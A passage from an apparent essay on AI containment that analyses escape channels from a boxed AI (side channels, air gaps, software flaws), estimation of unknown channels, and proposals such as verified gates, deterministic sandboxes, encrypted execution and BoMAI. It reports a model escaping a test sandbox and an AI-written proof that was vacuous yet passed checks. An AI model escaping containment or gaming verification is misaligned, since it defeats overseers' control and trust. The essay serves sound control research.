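Totals also depend on how finely an author divides the entries. A designer could cover sound with one line in a specification, such as "no sound may carry information out of the room." RAND's 2024 list has no entry for sound as such, although it has one for eavesdropping. In the 2026 list, listening falls under at least four further entries: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, surveillance through other devices, and the capture of reflections and vibrations. All four also include watching, and the first three explicitly include microphones. The noise of a computer's own components would probably belong under another entry, side-channel attacks.

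The channels could be divided even more finely. The 2026 examples of surveillance from inside a building include a listening device hidden in a carved seal, which the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945, and the devices that Australian agents planted in East Timor's cabinet room in 2004. Both belong to one entry, but a historian of espionage could reasonably give each type of device its own. Sound could then count as one channel, five or several dozen, even though the same amount of sound would escape.

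RAND's list, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, gives a vector its own entry only if it passes a five-part test. The criteria include whether the vector needs security measures distinct from those for other vectors and whether professionals can clearly tell it apart. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, likewise calls the 38 vectors "meaningfully distinct". The rule suits a company planning its defences, because searching a meeting room for microphones is a different job from screening its windows. The total is therefore a rough count of the jobs to be done, but a poor measure of danger, since one neglected job can matter more than ten others.

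The number 38 would also be the wrong value for *n* in *qⁿ*, because the formula assumes that any one channel is enough for an escape. RAND's vectors are individual techniques, and real attacks usually need several. RAND's experts counted a technique as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Getting past the guards at the front door would count, even though the attacker hasn't yet stolen anything.

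That makes 38 too high, but the same list can also undercount escape routes. One entry covers finding and using individual "zero-days", flaws that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has yet found or dealt with. All the zero-days in a particular box's software count as a single vector, even if any one of them would be enough to get out.

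## Why does the list keep growing, and what does its growth show?

One entry on RAND's list covers undiscovered software flaws, and people keep finding such flaws in large numbers. The main public register of known flaws is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which began in 1999 and gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number. The totals below add up the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

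| Year | New entries | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

Other trackers get slightly different figures. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives one count of 100,222 for 13 November and another of 97,664 for the following morning. Both are about twice the total for 2025.

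Side channels in processors have a shorter history. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws that together affected most of the computers then in use. By the end of 2025, researchers had published at least 20 further attacks of the same general type, with new ones every year. The exact total depends on whether an attack that works on two makers' chips counts once or twice.

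Most of the published methods for crossing an air gap come from one group, led by Mordechai Guri at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The group published its first method in 2014, and had published at least ten by the end of 2018 and more than 20 by the end of 2024. These methods use radio, heat, sound, light, magnetic fields, vibration and power lines.

### Where new channels come from

To show that a program can't get out, a designer has to reason about a simplified machine. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives the example of a program that never calls a networking function and so can't make network connections. This is true of the machine as programmers picture it, but the slides also list exceptions, including the memory-chip flaw that Kim and colleagues published in 2014. Programming languages treat memory as separate cells, while in a real chip the cells sit so close together that they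 can disturb each other electrically. The programmers' picture also leaves out heat, sound and radio waves, so a proof based on it can be valid and still miss a channel.

Sharing hardware creates leaks too. Processors run faster by sharing components between programs and by starting work before knowing whether the result will be needed. Spectre and Meltdown exploited traces of this early work. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, an essay about AI companies that use huge numbers of AI workers, argues that any shared resource forces a choice between inefficiency and side channels. For example, housemates who share a bathroom can tell when the others shower unless each has fixed hours, but with fixed hours the bathroom is often empty while someone waits to use it.

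The essay suggests that this pressure could grow. Human researchers accept some inefficiency from separate workspaces because the separation stops them from disrupting each other's work. AI workers might manage without it, and a company that wanted to use its chips more efficiently could then remove barriers that also provided security.

The list grows as new features create new openings. Programs that display text respond to special codes that change colours and move the cursor. This system of codes grew gradually from a terminal introduced in 1978, and nobody designed it to help contain an AI. Networking equipment for AI is at a much earlier stage, and Redwood Research points out that customers can program some of the new routers themselves. Efforts to improve security can also add flaws. A company that distrusts off-the-shelf code may hurriedly write a replacement that has had much less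 testing.

People also make connections that the plans don't show. Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's national cybersecurity centre, told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of security assessments at private companies, his teams had never found an industrial control network that was truly separate from the company's ordinary network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. Some of these were probably deliberate, but an owner who wrongly believes there is an air gap is unlikely to guard the connections. The containment slides predict that AI developers will similarly run their AGI experiments on networked computers because they need to get work done.

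The remaining cause is that more people are looking for flaws and recording them. According to the CVE Program, the number of organisations that can add entries to its register rose from 321 to 409 in the year to the third quarter of 2024. The team behind the Linux operating system joined them in February 2024 and began registering thousands of bug fixes. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for the high totals in 2024 and 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarises a forecast by the security association FIRST, adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

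### The circuit that became a radio

A search can find a channel even if the searcher doesn't know what it is looking for. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell showed this by accident in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted a computer to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The computer could set the switches between transistors on a physical board in an enormous number of ways. It tested many settings on the board, scored each circuit's output, kept the best, varied them and tested again.

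Engineers normally build an oscillator with a capacitor, which sets the timing, but the board had none. Some circuits still scored well. Bird and Layzell found that these circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby computers, using the board's wiring as an antenna, and amplifying them instead of generating a signal themselves. The researchers had not given the board a radio receiver, and the search program contained nothing about radio.

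This is good evidence that a designer's list of inputs and outputs can omit something physically present in the room. It is weaker evidence about escape, because the signal came in rather than going out, and the search received a score after every attempt, so it could build on partial successes. An AI that tried to signal through a wall might never learn whether anything had arrived. The radio also relied on known physics, since any radio engineer could have told Bird and Layzell that wires act as antennas.

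### AI joins the search

Until the spring of 2026, better record-keeping could account for the rise in registered vulnerabilities. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that the code-hosting site GitHub and the security company VulnCheck together added about 4,300 more entries in January to April 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That is as large as the net rise in Epoch AI's figures for those months, since changes elsewhere roughly cancelled out. Much of GitHub's increase came from giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own system. Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at less than 1% of the total, though he expected them to matter more later in the year.

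He also projected about 5,600 new entries for November. The actual number was 17,223.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities without human direction, and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. OpenAI launched a similar programme in May. KIberblick quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI-assisted search drives "a majority of what we're seeing". VulnCheck credits Anthropic itself with only 442 entries, or about 0.5% of the year's total. The other AI-assisted finds come from the many other researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools.

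OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one such system's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The system confirmed 948 flaws that could give an ordinary program an administrator's powers, and wrote a proposed repair for each. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or about $1,270 per confirmed flaw. People had been reading and testing this code for more than three decades. Many sandboxes depend on this kind of code, because the kernel does the job of Lampson's supervisor, the one component his customer had to trust.

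AI has also improved abruptly at exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. Anthropic gave two of its models the same flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, its developer, had since repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic reran the experiment. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

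### Estimating what nobody has found

Past growth doesn't prove that any unlisted channels remain, because the most recent discovery could have completed the list. To infer something about unknown channels, we need to look at the pattern of the discoveries as well as their number.

The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. Alan Turing had the basic idea, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose people have made *N* finds, and *N₁* of the kinds have turned up exactly once. Then

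*P*(the next find is of a new kind) ≈ *N₁* / *N*.

To see why, we can imagine that any one of the finds came last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other find shared its kind, meaning that its kind has turned up exactly once. So the share of finds that would have been surprises is *N₁/N*, and if the next find resembles the earlier ones, it has about the same chance of being a surprise.

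Suppose researchers have made 60 finds, 15 of which are of kinds seen only once. The chance that the next find is of a new kind is about 15/60, or 25%. The statistician Herbert Robbins proved in 1968 that the typical error of essentially this estimate is below 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of finds. Here that is about 13 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 15% or 35%, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

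If each find really has a 25% chance of being a new kind, the chance of at least one new kind in the next ten finds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Even a low rate leads to a high cumulative chance if the search goes on forever, just as a low yearly risk of escape does.

The estimate concerns the next find, not the number of kinds still missing. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound for that number, roughly *N₁*² / (2*N₂*), where *N₂* is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If five kinds in the invented case have turned up twice, at least 22 or so remain unseen. The formula gives only a lower bound because a kind that is extremely hard to find doesn't show up in the data.

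These two quantities can be very different. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that appear nowhere in his works. Yet of the 884,647 words in those works, 14,376 appear only once, so the chance that the next word in a newly discovered play would be new is only about 1.6%. Similarly, a mature list might still be missing a great many channels even if new ones rarely turned up.

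*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this kind of statistics to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Software testers already use the resulting estimate to judge whether another week of fuzzing is likely to find anything new.

The Linux run gives a rough idea of what a real search finds. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system exploited 948 of the 1,724 flaws identified, and mentions at least 10 previously unknown techniques. That is about one new technique per 95 successful attacks. This ratio isn't a Good–Turing estimate, which would require a count of the techniques that appeared only once, and a technique for exploiting flaws is different from a kind of flaw. But it suggests that nearly all finds are familiar and a few are new, even in some of the most heavily inspected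 code in the world.

The overlap between searchers also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unknown. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If other people had found those flaws independently, then everyone else had found about a third of the flaws in OpenAI's sample, and perhaps about a third of all flaws of this type, which would leave two-thirds unknown. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The proportion of unknown flaws is probably higher than two-thirds, because all searchers tend to find the easy ones first.

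### Weak points in the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that each find is a random draw from a fixed pool, but security research doesn't work that way. After Spectre and Meltdown, many researchers turned to the same parts of the processor and found closely related attacks. This adds finds without adding many new kinds, which lowers the estimate even though nobody has checked whether the neglected parts of the machine are safe.

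Academic publishing biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A university researcher gets more credit for the first leak through a new medium than for the fortieth through an old one. Published papers may therefore contain more kinds of leak that appear only once than a random sample would, which would make the estimate too high. We can't assume the two biases cancel out.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, which varies between catalogues. If we merged the kinds in the invented case into broader groups, and only three groups had a single find, the estimate would fall from 25% to 5%. For a box, it makes sense to divide channels by the defence used against them, as RAND does, because the designers would then have had no measure in place against a find of a new kind, except by luck.

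### Does a longer list mean a leakier box?

CVE entries stay in the register after the flaws are fixed, so the total can rise every year even while the software people use gets safer. This is a good reason not to count each of the 109,348 entries for 2026 as a way out of a box. Another is that most of them concern products that nobody would put in a box.

But every entry also describes a weakness that existed before it was found. The day before OpenAI's system found the 948 Linux flaws, a list of all known flaws would have missed most of them. Gamblin mentions 271 old bugs in Firefox that an Anthropic model found and Mozilla then fixed in one release. The important question for boxing is whether a box can contain flaws that its designers don't know about, and finds like these show that heavily used software did.

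Repairs also take time. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install repairs. In November, outages at several large organisations, including the US aviation regulator and Apple, suggested that rushed repairs were causing failures. A box's operators would have less software to maintain, but a hasty repair to one escape channel could open another.

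A designer could reduce the problem by using a small amount of software and never adding features. The code would then have a finite number of flaws, and each repair that introduced no new flaw would leave fewer. The growth of a register that covers the whole world's software doesn't count against this advantage of a purpose-built box. But people want to run newer and larger AI systems, which need new hardware and new code.

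### Are people just looking harder?

Much of the growth reflects greater effort to find flaws. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, told SecurityBrief that the change had come "not because software is suddenly less secure" but because people had become much better at finding flaws. The list is also an inaccurate count of the flaws that have been found. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares it with VulnDB, a commercial database, and concludes that at least 4,000 of the entries for 2025 do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. VulnDB also contains more than 116,000 flaws that have no CVE number.

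So the growth rate is very weak evidence about whether software is getting worse, or how quickly, but it does support the claim that earlier lists were incomplete. If people look twice as hard and find twice as many flaws, the extra flaws were there all along, and the length of the old list reflected how much effort people had put in. It would be reassuring if people searched much harder and found hardly anything. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so searches of the Linux kernel don't seem to have reached that point.

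The public list also lags behind what AI systems have already found. In May, Anthropic said that Claude had made 23,019 findings, but by July only 126 entries from its public record had become published CVEs, as The Next Web reported. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and a designer who relies on the public list can't know which are real until someone checks them.

### New entries of old kinds

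Most new vulnerabilities are of types known for decades. The Stack, a technology news site, found that more than 8,000 of the entries for 2025 were cross-site scripting, a website weakness that programmers know how to prevent. Cisco Talos, a security research group, attributed roughly 10,000 of that year's entries to cross-site scripting and two other familiar types. On this view, the list has grown mostly because the same types of vulnerability keep recurring, and designers who understand a few dozen types could prepare for nearly everything. *The AGI Containment Problem* similarly says "Vulns aren't magic", meaning that people can identify the types of vulnerability in advance and reduce the risk from each.

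Guri's work on air gaps fits this pattern. His group has published more than 20 methods, but they use only about seven physical media, and most of the later papers return to a medium from an earlier one. A designer who blocks all light from leaving the room has dealt with every method that uses light, including those nobody has published. (Whether the number of media is finite is a separate question.)

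This objection weakens the claim that completely new kinds of channel keep appearing. It does much less to show that a box is secure, because an AI can escape just as well through an old kind of flaw as through a new one. Programmers have known how to prevent cross-site scripting for decades and still produced 8,000 cases in a year. In the formula *qⁿ*, familiarity should raise *q*, the chance that the designers close a given channel, but evidently not to 100%.

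New kinds of escape channel also appear now and then, and they can be serious. Before 2018, most designers who put two customers on one processor didn't consider the traces left by work the processor does and then discards. This channel affected machines that companies had been selling for years. A few small teams found it independently within months of each other, so it can't have been far beyond human reach during the years it went unnoticed.

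### Few flaws ever get used

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws in the register. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed stable. The Next Web reported in July that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Gamblin estimated that fewer than 1% of the entries that GitHub and VulnCheck would add during the rest of 2026 would need urgent action. Google's researchers, who count differently, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 for all of 2025. Their count is still growing much more slowly than the register.

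This matters a lot to a company deciding which repairs to make first, but less to a boxed AI. Criminals can choose among millions of targets, so they pick the flaws that are easiest to use and ignore the rest. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the researchers suggested attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to study published repairs than to look for undiscovered flaws. A boxed AI has only one target. If the only flaw in its box were an awkward one that no criminal would bother with, the AI would still have a reason to work on it.

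The new entries also don't look especially trivial. By Epoch AI's figures, 41% of new CVE entries in October 2025 were rated high or critical in severity. In October 2026 the share was 50%, of a total four times as large. The organisation that registers a flaw often rates it too, so the ratings are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that searchers have run out of serious flaws and moved on to minor ones.

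### From human searchers to a superintelligence

The Good–Turing estimate has a much bigger problem when the next searcher is a superintelligence, because it predicts the next find by people like those who made the earlier finds. If a superintelligence draws from a different pool, the chance that its next find is a new kind could be anything from zero to 100%, and no statistic about the old finds can narrow that range.

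Such predictions can fail badly, as 2026 showed. Gamblin's projection for November used data up to the end of April, before most of the new AI searching showed up in the register, and was too low by a factor of three. Google's researchers also concluded that AI was changing the types of vulnerability that people discover. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine. The Firefox experiment shows that a flaw's usefulness also depends on who has it.

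A boxed superintelligence might do worse than these figures suggest. The AI systems that searched Linux could read its code and test their attacks on a working copy, and Guri's team had a laboratory with a receiver at the other end. A boxed AI might have no copy of its own box, no instruments and no second chance if an early attempt set off an alarm. The operators could also let other AI systems search the box for flaws first and repair those they found, which would remove many of the easier ones.

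These handicaps are greatest for physical channels, where the AI has to know what is in the room and whether anything is listening. They are much smaller for software, because a superintelligence could probably work out a lot about common programs from general knowledge, and a failed attempt can look like an ordinary crash. For software at least, the experience of 2026 suggests that a rate measured on human searchers is too low for better ones. It doesn't establish how much too low the rate is, or that a small, carefully built box contains any flaw.

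## Can all channels be closed at once by proof or by physics?

The length of the list would not matter if designers could close every channel of a given kind without knowing each one. A mathematical proof can cover cases nobody has thought of, and the laws of physics apply to a superintelligence too. But the best-known mathematical result about boxing is negative.

### Containment and the halting problem

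The impossibility argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, published in final form in 2021, builds on the halting problem, which is to determine from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure gets this right for every program. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

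Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), always tells us correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program gets to its harmful part only if *T* stops, so it harms people exactly when *T* stops.
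4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore tell us whether *T* stops, whatever *T* and *I* are.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that an ideal computer can run, and that at least one harmful action is available to it. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need Harm, so no algorithm can carry it out in every case. The same argument works with "leaks information" in place of "harms people". Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

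### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that every box must fail. Containment is defined as blocking everything harmful and allowing everything harmless, and a computer that is switched off does the first perfectly. The theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly, but one that labels programs "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and rejects everything not labelled "safe", can avoid ever approving a harmful program. It will also reject some useful programs, and for a superintelligence it might reject nearly all of them.

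Undecidability in general also doesn't prevent us from settling particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the tiny idealised programs that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them all, and when the paper appeared, about 40 programs with only five internal states had resisted analysis. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Understanding programs that fit on an index card had taken decades, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to analyse a superintelligence, but the general theorem was not the obstacle.

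Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so what it will do can always be computed in principle, though the calculation could take far longer than the age of the universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of this. They grant that formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think it can't help with superintelligence, because a machine needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone could verify the box, which can be small and simple however complicated its contents are, and can be checked without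 predicting what the AI will do.

They also accept that approximate methods can reduce the error rate, but only to one that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". That might be fine for a short test, but in a permanent box the risk accumulates. If a checker wrongly approves one in a million harmful actions, it has about a 63% chance of approving at least one by the time it has judged a million of them.

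### Proving the gate correct

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) is a recent example of verifying the box and ignoring the AI's intentions. Moon and Varshney verify an agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file or calling a tool. The framework is a gate because the model can request an action but only the framework can carry it out.

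Their proof assumes nothing about what the AI wants or how clever it is. The researchers treat the AI as a source of arbitrary requests and require the gate to handle every possible one correctly. They first write a simplified model of the gate and prove that no sequence of requests can make it break the safety policy. They then prove that every step the detailed version can take corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one, so the detailed version never breaks the policy either.

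They applied this to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework whose interface has four types of action. The policy lets the AI read files only inside its own workspace, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The Dafny proof checker confirmed each part of the proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

A proof that a channel is closed covers every request an AI could make, including those only a smarter AI would think of. The chance that the channel is closed therefore no longer depends on who is trying to get out. The argument from escape channels suggests people can't have this kind of security, but the proof provides it for the channel it covers.

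The guarantee depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the AI can do to the outside world goes through the gate. Flaws in the operating system or the hardware could let the AI bypass the gate. The proof also leaves out timing and side channels, so it secures the gate without establishing how many other channels exist. It covers the form of an action but not the meaning of a message, so a persuasive lie passes through if the policy permits messages at all.

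A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong thing. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs. In one trial, a model that could see the framework's code had to fill in a template that had no suitable field for the program's main action. The model left the closest field empty, so the safety property was true only because it had nothing to apply to. The result still passed all three of the team's automatic quality checks.

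A gate is also only as strict as its list of permitted actions. Moon and Varshney point out that if the list includes "run any command", the guarantee is only as strong as whatever limits that command. So the proof offers more protection when the interface is narrow, but people who want useful work from the AI will usually want a wide one.

### Verifying the walls

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos got out of a test sandbox in April 2026, Blain proposed in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) that sandbox code be checked with a solver before a model is put inside. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations.

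Dominik Blain's tool, COBALT, focuses on arithmetic mistakes. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that is too big wraps round to a small one, like a car's mileage counter passing 99,999. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for each of *n* items and stores the total as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. The solver quickly finds a value of *n* for which the total wraps round. If the program first rejects any *n* above 268,435,455, the largest possible total is 4,294,967,280, which fits. The solver then proves that no permitted *n* causes the mistake, so one added line has closed the flaw for every input.

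COBALT flagged mistakes of this general type in four established projects, including NASA flight software and the widely used encryption library wolfSSL. wolfSSL's developers confirmed the mistake in their library the same day and fixed it, but they didn't confirm that it affected security.

The guarantee is much narrower than the one for the gate. COBALT looks for only a few classes of flaw and, as Blain notes, would miss others. It also analyses a simplified extract of the code, so a warning may concern something that can't happen in the full program, and a clean result covers only what the extract represents. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which flaw Mythos used, so nobody outside the company can say whether COBALT would have caught it. Blain claims only that it should have if the flaw was arithmetic, the source code was available in a suitable form, and the tool covers its pattern.

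Klein and colleagues produced a stronger proof of this sort in 2009. They proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires whatever programs run on top of it. This is a remarkable answer to Lampson's worry that the customer has to trust the supervisor. But seL4 has under 10,000 lines of code, while the driver for a single graphics processor can have well over a million, and the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

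The work involved is becoming less of an obstacle. Each of Moon and Varshney's runs used only a few million tokens (fragments of text), counting both AI input and output, to produce specifications and proofs that would once have needed specialists. If that continues, verifying a whole sandbox may become practical. People would still have to choose the specification, and the proof would still describe an idealised machine.

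### Keeping information out

A box can leak inwards as well as outwards. In *Side-channels* (2022), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argues that inward leaks are far easier to control.

Someone outside a computer can study what it is doing with any instrument physics allows, such as a microphone or a precise clock, but a program inside has only the instruments its designers provide. If the program is purely deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, it computes the same thing in a London basement as it would on another planet. It therefore can't learn where it is, or anything else about its surroundings, just by running.

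Dalrymple's proposal requires a sandbox with no source of unpredictability, so it has no clock, network or random numbers, and its memory corrects its own errors. To keep the data from revealing anything about our world, he suggests using only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where the AI's builders were octopus-like creatures made of silicon compounds. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself would qualify, but a copy of the internet would not.

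An AI that has never encountered human psychology would find it hard to manipulate a gatekeeper, and one that knows nothing about its computer would find it hard to attack that computer. Dalrymple said he would "bet the farm" that a task-specific AI trained this carefully could not learn any virology through side channels.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that rounding errors can reveal how a calculation was divided among processors, which hints at the type of machine. Dalrymple thought that alien engineers would arrive at much of the same computer arithmetic, but the reader answered that each small design choice reveals a little more about the machine. Another reader suggested that an undiscovered hardware flaw could serve as a hidden clock and reopen many known leaks. Dalrymple replied that blockchain programs already run deterministically on thousands of different machines,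 because the system depends on identical results.

A third objection was that cosmic rays and faulty chips occasionally change a stored bit. Dalrymple cited measurements of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults is between 0.0002 and 0.06, and most likely there would be none. A permanent box would accumulate more. At the same rates, 100,000 devices would have about 2 to 175 faults in ten years. But the AI could learn almost nothing about the world from a randomly flipped bit, so this channel looks negligible even over very long periods.

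The data is a bigger problem, because an AI that knows nothing about people, chemistry or computers can't design a drug or improve a power grid. The method suits abstract mathematics and some simulated engineering, but more practical tasks require giving the AI more facts, and each one weakens the protection. Keeping the AI ignorant of its surroundings would also make an outward channel harder to use without closing it.

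### Running an AI in code

In 2010, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed closing the outward channels with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple version of the principle uses addition. Two colleagues want a third person to add their salaries without learning either one. Each colleague adds a secret number to their salary and gives the third person the result. The third person adds the two disguised figures, and the colleagues subtract both secret numbers from the total to get their combined salary. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this from addition to any computation, and Craig Gentry published the first workable scheme in 2009.

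Christiano suggested encrypting the AI's whole program and running it encrypted. The computer would do the same kinds of arithmetic on random-looking data whatever the AI was thinking, and the AI's answer would also be encrypted. An automatic test, itself running encrypted, would check the answer. The operators would decrypt a single bit showing whether the answer passed, and would decrypt the answer itself only if it had.

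Encrypting the AI's computation is an ingenious way to deal with unknown channels, because the designers wouldn't need to know a channel existed to guard against it. Suppose the AI found an unlisted way to make the machine's heat or radio noise depend on its thoughts. Anyone who could detect the difference would have distinguished one encrypted computation from another, which the encryption is supposed to make infeasible.

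The scheme assumes that the encryption is unbreakable in practice and that the AI never gets the secret key. Nobody has proved that the encryption is unbreakable. Gentry's method depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and a superintelligence would be the opponent most likely to solve them. The operators also can't watch the AI think, and they need an automatic test that a deceptive answer can't pass. Such a test exists for some mathematical problems but not for most of the questions people would want to ask. Christiano at first hoped to test whether the AI had designed a provably friendly successor, but later added that certifying friendliness is probably very difficult.

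*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* tries to remove the unproved assumption. It adopts Min Liang's scheme for quantum computers, in which the encrypted data contains no information about its contents, however much computing power an attacker has. Encryption would make programs at most three times slower, whereas the schemes for ordinary computers are either too limited or too slow to be practical. The plan also calls for a computer to check the proof. The project was at a very early stage, and the author reported being able to calculate 15 + 1 on a quantum computer.

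Still, the author estimates a chance of around 95% that a superintelligence could find a flaw in the finished box, even if thousands of cryptographers thought it sound. One reason is the 131-B2, a machine the US Army and Navy used to encrypt messages in the Second World War. Its encryption method had perfect secrecy, but in 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that the machine gave off radio signals that revealed the original text. The mathematics was correct but didn't cover radio signals. The author thinks the quantum scheme avoids this problem, because the 131-B2 leaked while encrypting the messages, not during later work on the encrypted data. The 95% figure is a personal guess, but it is notable because the author wants to build the box.

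### An AI with nothing to gain outside

The proposals so far are meant to contain an AI that wants to get out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a sealed room with an AI that has no incentive to influence the outside world. The AI's name, BoMAI, stands for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence".

BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. The work is divided into episodes, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode automatically, with no reward for any steps that remain. By the time the operator can carry anything out of the room, the rewards are fixed, so a plan to take over the world would earn BoMAI nothing. The design therefore uses the box to remove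 the AI's motive to escape, which is a premise of the argument from escape channels.

This reasoning has a gap, which Cohen and colleagues work to close. The AI has to learn how its rewards work, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the reward the operator gave. It might then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving, the operator has someone alter that number. If nobody had tampered with the memory before, this belief would fit all of the AI's experience.

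To discourage it, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI prefer theories of the world that need little memory during an episode. A theory that uses *ℓ* units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to *β^ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 1/2, each extra unit halves the weight. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so theories in which outside events affect the current reward start with much lower weights. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0.

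The theorem shows that BoMAI eventually becomes safe, but not when. For the period before that, the paper offers only informal reasons for optimism, chiefly that BoMAI should learn early on that an open door means no more reward. The proof also assumes that the true theory of the world is among those BoMAI considers, and that accurate but dangerous theories need more memory. The preliminary evidence for the second assumption comes from ten simulated tasks, where good AI players of the larger tasks tended to use bigger networks.

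BoMAI is also impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. And it maximises its reward by definition, whereas companies train neural networks, which may pursue something other than the reward they were trained on. The result is valuable mainly because it shows that a very capable AI need not want power over the outside world, but it doesn't yet provide a way to build one.

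The room designed by Cohen and colleagues is an attempt at a complete physical barrier. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside.

They justify the design by listing the only ways information can cross space: waves in matter, pieces of matter, light (including radio) and gravitational waves. The hardest to block is sound travelling through the solid support that holds up the inner room. They propose to weaken these vibrations and mask the rest with random noise, so even this extravagant box is designed only to limit the leak to a chosen number of bits per episode.

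### A speed limit for every medium

The mathematics of burying a signal in noise goes back to the 1940s. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of a noisy channel as

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

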